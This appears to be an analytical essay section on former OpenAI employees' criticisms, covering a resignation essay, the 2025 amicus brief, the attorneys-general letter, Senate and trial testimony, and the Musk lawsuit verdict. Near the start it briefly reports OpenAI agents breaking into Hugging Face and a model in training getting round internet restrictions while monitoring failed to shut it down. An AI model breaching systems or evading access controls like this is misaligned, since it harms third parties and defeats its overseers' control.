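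Robinson argued that a company that looks for problems and then improves its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Such failures are tolerable while they are small, but he thought they were growing as the models became more capable. His main example was OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face that summer.

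The Chinese technology publication 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes another example from the essay. After OpenAI had strengthened its controls, a model in training got round restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, though OpenAI had designed it to do so. This is good evidence for Robinson's argument, because trial and error is supposed to make the second attempt work.

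The iterative deployment that Brundage defended differs from the practice Robinson criticised. With GPT-2, OpenAI held back the larger versions while it studied the smaller ones, whereas Robinson described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a more cautious launch schedule would not have prevented the break-in.

He wanted labs to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

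The comparison has limits. Nuclear engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail, whereas Robinson thought researchers lacked even a complete definition of alignment. Aviation also became safe partly by investigating crashes, which is a form of trial and error. His answer depends on how bad the worst failure could be, because nobody could learn from permanently losing control of AI the way an airline can learn from a crash. He cited Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and thought there was a real risk of this in the near future. Readers who consider that risk remote will find much less reason to give up trial and error, though they might still want a working monitoring system.

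Many readers were more interested in Robinson's money. 爱范儿 reports that most of the 146 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, questioned his motives, and that one person on X wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose their shares. Disclosure would be useful because former employees who still hold equity have a stake in the company's success, but it wouldn't show whether the shutdown system failed. Other commenters defended him, arguing that few people without money could afford to speak.

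Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. He had considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come partly from outside the company.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. In the same week, as Constantin reported, OpenAI did hold a model back, shelving the launch of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. Pusateri also promised tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. Those measures address the failures that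 Robinson listed. In the statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, Pusateri didn't mention hiring people from aviation or nuclear power, which was probably the easiest of Robinson's suggestions to adopt.

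## The 2025 court brief by twelve former OpenAI employees

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Steven Adler, asked a federal court in California to let them file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They opposed the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. An amicus, or "friend of the court", brief comes from people who are not parties to a case, and the judge may refuse it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused theirs on 1 May. Four days later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

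### Musk's lawsuit and the proposed restructuring

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had obtained his donations by promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and had then used it to build a business that would make them rich. He put his loss at $44 million. OpenAI denied the allegations and countersued two days before the former employees filed their brief. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said the claim that it planned to "convert" to a for-profit was false, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and be among the richest in history.

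In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests (OpenAI, 2024). The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

The change in directors' legal duties mattered most. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff wanted to delay a profitable model by six months. The nonprofit's directors had to put the mission first, so they could approve the delay even if it wiped out the year's profits. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also approve it, but they would have to consider the shareholders' losses. The advocacy group Encode pointed out in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) that these directors would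 also owe no legal duty to the public under Delaware law.

OpenAI wanted the change because it needed investors, who were asking for ordinary shares. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round. This condition was a serious problem for a company with such large computing bills, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control as well as the cap on investors' profits.

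### The twelve signatories

Besides Adler, the group included four people who had signed the "right to warn" letter: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright. The others were Krueger, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group.

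All twelve had worked at OpenAI at some point between 2018 and 2024. Five gave their dates of employment when they signed *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter published later that month. Hilton was there from 2018 to 2023, Krueger and Sastry from 2019 to 2024, Adler from 2020 to 2024, and Kokotajlo from 2022 to 2024.

None of the twelve was at OpenAI when Musk agreed to fund it in 2015, so they could not support his case with direct knowledge of what its founders had promised him. They did know what OpenAI had told its own staff over the next several years.

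### The argument about nonprofit control

NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* quotes the former employees' argument that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission". They thought OpenAI could keep some of its promises only if the nonprofit remained in charge.

Their best example was the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports their argument that nobody could believe this promise under the new structure. Shareholders would lose a lot of money if OpenAI stood aside, so they would want it to race ahead, perhaps by cutting corners on safety.

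This is a good argument about incentives, because the promise would cost investors most just when it applied. But OpenAI already had investors who would have hated to see it stand aside. The nonprofit's directors had also used their strongest power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but they reversed the decision within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Such a board might well have failed to stop the company during a race. The former employees were right that the plan would remove a legal safeguard, but that safeguard was weaker in practice than their argument implied.

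### Recruitment and the Charter

The former employees also described how OpenAI had used its structure to recruit. They recalled executives repeatedly telling staff that the nonprofit's oversight was essential to the company's strategy. Some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they trusted that oversight to keep OpenAI responsible. They cited Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate that the nonprofit controlled the business and that its main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

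The former employees concluded that removing the nonprofit's control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". Their account of what recruits heard is valuable evidence because only people who had worked there could give it. Turning down a job at a competitor is also a better sign of sincerity than claiming to care about the mission, although OpenAI's pay and research could have attracted the same people.

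The former employees' point about recruitment is less useful as an argument about the public interest. A company can disappoint the people it recruited and still benefit humanity, which the nonprofit exists to serve. To connect the recruits' disappointment to the public interest, the former employees had to rely on their argument about incentives.

### Markov's declaration

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Anthropic, added his own three-page declaration. He wrote mainly about Altman's honesty, in much harsher language than that in the rest of the filing.

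According to Futurism, Altman told staff at a company-wide meeting in 2024 that he had not known about the clause threatening departing employees' equity. Vox then published documents with his signature. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", and that he was very likely lying about other important matters.

Markov wrote that OpenAI had presented its Charter to staff as "the foundational document guiding all of our strategic decisions". He came to see it as a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic people but did nothing to restrain the company's growth.

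Markov's conclusions go further than his evidence. The signatures don't prove that Altman had read the equity clause, and even if he lied about it, that wouldn't show that OpenAI's leaders were insincere about the Charter. The restructuring plan, which Markov cited as further confirmation, is decent evidence that by 2024 they were willing to abandon the structure that protected the Charter, but they could have believed in the Charter when they wrote it in 2018.

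His declaration is also in some tension with the brief, because if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, the public had less to lose from the restructuring. The two could still be reconciled, since a state attorney general can enforce a legal duty even after managers have ignored it.

Markov's job gave him an interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

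### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", and that it was adopting the same legal form as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". It did not directly address the accusations against Altman.

The first part of the reply didn't address the former employees' objection, because they expected the nonprofit to survive but objected to its losing control. The comparison with Anthropic was more effective, because OpenAI could fairly ask why it shouldn't be a public benefit corporation when Markov was willing to work at one. *Not for Private Gain* offers an answer in a footnote. Its signatories accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but they wanted to hold OpenAI to the higher standard it had set for itself, because it had repeatedly benefited from being a charity.

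Filing in Musk's case also made it easier for OpenAI to portray its critics as his allies. Markov wrote on X that his position had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". But Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, immediately welcomed the filing as confirmation of "what we already knew", as Ghaffary and Nayak reported in *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*.

### Why the judge refused the brief

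The former employees filed their brief to oppose requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss the lawsuit, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). When a defendant makes such a request, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Judge Gonzalez Rogers therefore had to assume that OpenAI had made the promises Musk described, so evidence that it had said similar things to its staff could not help her decide the requests.

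In a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. She didn't suggest that the assertions were false. Courts normally hear such facts from witnesses, whom the other side can question under oath.

The former employees still got much of what they wanted from the ruling. Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to pursue claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of an implied contract, and she had already allowed his claim for breach of charitable trust. She rejected others, including one for false advertising. Musk couldn't show that OpenAI's public statements of December 2015 had misled him, because he had helped write them and had agreed to fund the project months earlier. The former employees, who weren't suing, had a better case that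 OpenAI's public promises had influenced their decisions.

The court had, however, accepted Encode's brief a few months earlier, when Musk was asking for a preliminary injunction to freeze the restructuring until the trial. Judges consider the public interest when they decide whether to grant one, so an outside group's view of it was relevant. Encode's brief also contained facts, including opinion polls on AI, and OpenAI and Microsoft had refused to consent to it. The stage of the case therefore probably mattered more than how factual each brief was.

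Encode argued that the restructuring would remove one of the nonprofit's emergency powers. It quoted an October 2022 text message in which Altman wrote that OpenAI's capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The board of a public benefit corporation could not cancel ordinary shareholders' equity in this way.

The court's acceptance of the brief did not mean it agreed with the argument. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction because he had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", as Fortune (2025) reported, but she offered to speed up the trial. In January 2026, she sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

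### The letter to the attorneys general

On 23 April 2025, before the judge had ruled on the brief, more than 30 people published *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI needed approval from both because its nonprofit held its assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware. Bonta and Jennings could therefore protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose even if Musk lost.

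Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI. Five of them, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry, had also signed the brief. The other five were Scott Aaronson, Page Hedley, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several law professors signed too.

They identified six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure. They expected the plan to end the mission's priority over profit and the directors' duty to the mission, which attorneys general could enforce. By default, the nonprofit would also no longer own any AGI that OpenAI built. Press reports suggested that the cap on investors' profits would also end. OpenAI had not said whether it would keep a mostly independent board or the promise to stop competing with a safer project.

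OpenAI had emphasised how rich the nonprofit would become. The signatories replied that no price could make up for losing control, and compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also pointed out that OpenAI was offering the nonprofit shares in exchange for its existing claim on profits, so it might receive nothing for giving up control, just as a part-owner with the deciding vote would receive nothing for giving up that vote if they merely kept their stake.

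The signatories also considered whether OpenAI needed the change to stay ahead of less responsible competitors. They argued that OpenAI's mission was to make AGI go well, not to build it first, and that the company could instead help another American lab or the US government. That would work only if the other organisation was at least as careful as OpenAI, which they didn't try to show. One reason they gave for doubting OpenAI was that it had "reneged" on its promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety, but the promise was worded so loosely that a breach is hard to prove.

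OpenAI told Goldman that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and again said that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic. After Goldman (2025) published *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, the organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation and be a large shareholder in it. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

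The newsletter Obsolete thought that this was a smaller concession than it first seemed. It obtained a letter of 15 May from OpenAI's lawyers to Bonta, confirming that the nonprofit could dismiss the corporation's directors. But those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. *Not for Private Gain* found that the new plan would abolish the profit cap and that its five other safeguards were still at risk. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief told investors that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed".

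SoftBank cared about getting ordinary shares, so its reaction doesn't show that the nonprofit gained nothing. The nonprofit could now replace the corporation's directors if they refused to delay a dangerous model. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have been only a shareholder. But its directors would have to be willing to overrule the company and able to withstand the backlash.

### The October 2025 settlement

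Jennings announced on 28 October that she would not object to the restructuring, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta didn't oppose it either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), OpenAI agreed to these terms:

- The nonprofit would control the corporation and could appoint and remove its directors.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the development of OpenAI's technology and could stop the release of a new product.
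- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not also sit on the corporation's board.

The committee's power to stop a release comes close to what the former employees wanted, because its members answer to the nonprofit. The requirement for separate directors is much weaker, since nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board could also help run the company they were supposed to supervise.

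Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but its quick reversal supports his broader point.

### How much the former employees influenced the outcome

The brief probably had little direct effect on OpenAI's decision. The judge refused it, and OpenAI changed course after talks with officials who could block the restructuring. Jennings had been reviewing the plan for more than six months when the former employees went to court. Her office later said that OpenAI had changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, in a statement reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

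Both Altman and Jennings had reasons to describe events as they did. Jennings, as an elected official, stood to benefit from taking credit, and Altman was unlikely to give credit to people who had supported a lawsuit against him. Still, they agree that the attorneys general were important, and the legal position makes their accounts believable.

Others were also putting pressure on OpenAI. Meta had asked Bonta to pause the restructuring, and a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned him to stop it. In February a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI rejected the bid, but the offer made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth little. The ruling of 1 May also left OpenAI facing a trial over whether it had broken its promises to remain a charity.

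*Not for Private Gain* probably mattered more than the brief, because its signatories wrote to the people with the power to act. They also focused on keeping the nonprofit in control, whereas the coalition of California nonprofits had focused on getting it a fair price. Within two weeks, OpenAI's May announcement gave the signatories part of what they had asked for. But Encode had argued for nonprofit control the previous December, and the letter's authority came as much from its law professors and Nobel laureates as from OpenAI's former staff. The former employees could add first-hand knowledge that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit's control as a serious promise when hiring them.

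## Testimony under oath, in the Senate and in court

William Saunders and Rosie Campbell, who both signed the brief that Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused, have also testified under oath. Saunders testified voluntarily before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, and Campbell testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were more senior and had not made their complaints about Altman public, also gave sworn accounts in the lawsuit.

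### Saunders before the Senate

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team that became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024. His most specific allegation to the senators, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

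The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 had not reached the systems that held the models. Saunders was describing a weakness that insiders could exploit, but a spy might also have been able to use it by recruiting one engineer or taking over one engineer's account. He didn't claim that anyone had stolen a model. He was describing his own time at the company, so his testimony is little evidence of OpenAI's security after February 2024.

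Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". When senators questioned him, he said the company often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). He said its goal of "maintaining research velocity" also made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. This explanation is more useful than the general complaint because it could be checked against OpenAI's launch plans.

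He thought a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, by September 2027. He put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about that time at 10% or more, though he expected it to take longer. An oath adds little to a forecast like this, and the absence of a catastrophe would not by itself refute it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Jan Leike's resignation posts and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders, whom Leike had managed, supplied some of the detail that Leike had left out. He said OpenAI was not ready to keep a dangerous model from being stolen, to stop users from tricking it into helping with a biological weapon, or to supervise a model smarter than its supervisors. But no lab had solved these problems, and Saunders didn't name a decision by OpenAI that had made them worse.

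Saunders was under oath and could be prosecuted if he knowingly lied, but nobody at the hearing tested his account. OpenAI had no witness there. Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, asked him mostly friendly questions. They were promoting their own plan for regulating AI, which Saunders partly endorsed.

Two of the other witnesses had also worked for AI developers. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that people working on safety found it harder to win promotion because they couldn't prove they had prevented anything. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, said that both of his safety teams there had since disappeared.

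The fourth witness was Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts, and asked her whether it was accurate. Toner replied that "it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She had voted to dismiss Altman, so the fact that she did not call his statement false counts in OpenAI's favour. She was also holding back, since she still had confidentiality obligations and took her examples of safety failures from public reports.

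### The letter on SB 1047

Less than four weeks before the hearing, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had written to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of its legislature in support of SB 1047. The bill would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and protected employees who reported serious risks to the state's attorney general.

OpenAI (2024) had come out against California's AI safety bill the day before. Jason Kwon argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI also warned that the bill could drive talent out of California.

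Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, answered that Congress was unlikely to act and that the federal proposals OpenAI preferred didn't protect whistleblowers. They called the fear of an exodus contrived, because the bill would cover anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. They pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to most of what the bill required, and concluded that its complaints "don't seem in good faith".

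The former employees make a good point about the exodus, since a lab could not have escaped the bill by moving to Texas. Their accusation of bad faith is weaker, because a company can intend to keep a voluntary promise and still object to a state penalising it for falling short, or worry that other states will pass conflicting laws.

The letter also stated as fact that OpenAI had fired a colleague, evidently Leopold Aschenbrenner, "in part for raising concerns about security practices". OpenAI disputes that account of the firing. Saunders left the dismissal out of his written Senate testimony and described security weaknesses from his own time at the company, which made the sworn account more valuable than the letter. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

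### Sutskever's deposition

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and for more than a year did not publicly explain why he had voted to dismiss Altman. On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in a pretrial deposition.

In the pages published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent a 52-page memo to three directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He hid the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

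The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed at the time, because he wrote it before the dismissal and before he founded a competing company. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy showed that it is much weaker evidence that he was right. Most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati. It alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He hadn't checked with several other people named in the memo either because, he said, "it didn't occur to me".

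The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was meant to approve major models before release. Sutskever admitted he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone to the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. Eddy asked whether Sutskever had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and Sutskever didn't answer.

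Sutskever said he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. This explanation doesn't support Salib's earlier interpretation of the resignation as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Sutskever might have had a financial reason to be tactful, because he still held OpenAI equity, which had risen in value, and believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. Those interests make his criticism of Altman more credible, since he could have lost money by damaging the company, but he also now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

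Sutskever repeated the main accusation before the jury on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he had said only that he had considered removing Altman for that long, and that he gathered the screenshots after at least one director asked for them.

### Murati's testimony and her 2022 memo

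On 6 May 2026, the jury watched a recording of Murati's deposition. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Kwon, who then ran the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

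Sutskever had known of this episode only at second hand. Murati had spoken to both Altman and Kwon, so her testimony is much better evidence that Altman told her something untrue. It doesn't establish that he knew it was untrue, and she also described the problem as a "misalignment" between the two men, which could mean a misunderstanding. Her testimony also doesn't show that OpenAI released the model without a review.

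The trial also revealed a document in which Murati listed her complaints about Altman on 30 September 2022. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she had apparently given it to him directly. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that staff kept having to change priorities. She also complained that Altman cared about reaching $100 million in revenue but not about how the company got there. She asked him to bring his concerns to her so that she wouldn't hear them from others.

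Murati wrote down her complaints about Altman more than a year before the board dismissed him and well before Musk sued, so she can't have invented them to help either side in court. But most of them could describe any badly run start-up. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that she said her issue with Altman was not about safety.

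The law firm WilmerHale similarly found a breakdown of trust. Still, management is hard to separate from safety when a chief executive gives his chief technology officer false information about a safety review.

Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She told the court that after his dismissal OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return, though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Her signature is another reason not to treat the letter as a vote of confidence in Altman.

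### Campbell and the safety teams

Campbell testified in person on 7 May. She said that when she joined OpenAI in 2021, it was "very research-focused" and people commonly talked about AGI and safety, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She then watched the company become more focused on products. After OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, she couldn't find another job there doing the same work, Piedmont Exedra reported.

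Campbell had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience with safety than those they replaced. She cited GPT-4's release in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. She said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed reliable habits before it built more powerful models.

The public already knew that OpenAI had closed its safety teams, and the closures don't prove that it did less safety work overall. Campbell added an employee's account of what the closures meant in practice. She gave it under oath, while Leike and Brundage were not under oath when they explained their departures.

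OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that a lab would probably need a great deal of money to build AGI, which supported the company's reason for seeking investors. But she maintained that building superintelligence without proper safety measures would not fit the mission she had joined to pursue.

Under cross-examination, Campbell also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, though she called this her "speculative opinion". The answer embarrassed Musk, who was presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose. It helped OpenAI less than it hurt Musk, because a lab can be more careful than xAI and still not be careful enough. But without the cross-examination, the jury would have heard only the part of her opinion that suited Musk.

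### What directors said the board was told

Toner and McCauley, who had supervised OpenAI from outside, knew less than Campbell about its daily safety work but more about what Altman told the board. In a video deposition reported by Fortune (2026), Toner attributed Altman's dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than to any single event. Sutskever had helped start the dismissal process by confiding his own concerns to her.

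McCauley gave examples. According to TechCrunch, she said Altman had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT and had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner. McCauley knew firsthand that the claim about her was false, but she would have had to learn from the other director what Altman had said.

More broadly, she said the directors depended on Altman for information and did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in what they were hearing. This seriously weakens the argument that nonprofit control protected the public, because a board can't use its legal power to stop a release it hasn't been told about.

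Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported McCauley's account of ChatGPT, recalling the board's "extreme concern" that the company had released it without telling them. But Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so McCauley is the more independent witness.

OpenAI could use some of Sutskever's deposition against the directors. He thought they had rushed Altman's dismissal because they were inexperienced in board matters. He also recalled that within a day or two they had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner had seemed the most supportive. He had opposed it, and the talks ended quickly. The discussions make the directors look less neutral, though a board that believed in the Charter might have thought that handing OpenAI to another safety-minded lab was consistent with it.

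### OpenAI's defence and Musk's interests

Musk sought Altman's removal from the board, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring and $150 billion in damages for the company's charitable arm. Any of these could also have helped xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt argued that Musk cared at least as much about profiting from AGI as OpenAI's team did. Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

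Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI maintained that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it. Altman also testified that he and the other founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

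That principle is hard to reconcile with McCauley's complaint that too much at OpenAI depended on one chief executive. But if Altman's account of Musk's demands is right, the alternative in OpenAI's early years may have been a lab that Musk controlled rather than one that a nonprofit board supervised more effectively.

Safety was a side issue in the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, as quoted in The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Musk's lawyers mostly used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's honesty. This approach helped establish what he had told colleagues and directors, but it left little reason for anyone to ask how well OpenAI had tested a particular model or whether it had fixed the security weaknesses Saunders described.

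David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial about a board's duties as an expert witness for Musk's side, which paid him $1,500 an hour. He was told to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely claimed that it didn't need one. Of these two assumptions, Murati had testified only to the false claim. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That view is reasonable, but an expert's answer to a hypothetical question can't prove that the release happened that way.

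Microsoft's lawyer asked Schizer whether OpenAI's nonprofit lacked the money for any part of its mission, given that its stake was worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer replied that a more diligent board could have secured even more. Neither answer addressed the twelve former employees' worry about control.

### The verdict of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the remaining claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" that Musk had sued too late. His lawyer reserved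 the right to appeal.

OpenAI won the case because the jury decided that Musk had missed the deadline, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had lied to Murati or misled the board. The jury would have had to reject Musk's claims even if it had believed all of Campbell's and McCauley's testimony.

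## Former staff of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Between 2023 and 2025, former employees of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta criticised their companies less often than former OpenAI employees did, and usually over different issues. Google's critics objected mainly to its military work, while those who left xAI and Meta complained about how the companies treated staff. Anthropic's best-known critic, Jacob Coxon, did not speak publicly until September 2026.

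### Hinton's resignation from Google

Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, according to *Fortune* (2023). He left ten years later, aged 75, and told *The New York Times* in an interview published on 1 May 2023 that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it.

Hinton thought the newspaper had implied that he left to criticise Google, and corrected it the same day. In a tweet that appears in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

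Hinton was warning about AI rather than criticising his employer. He feared that bad actors would misuse the technology, and that fear could be justified even if every lab behaved perfectly. Jan Leike, by contrast, was criticising OpenAI's own priorities when he complained that it put products ahead of safety.

In an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, Hinton said of speaking freely about safety, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He didn't claim that Google had forbidden him to speak. He also thought his praise for the company would be more credible once he had left.

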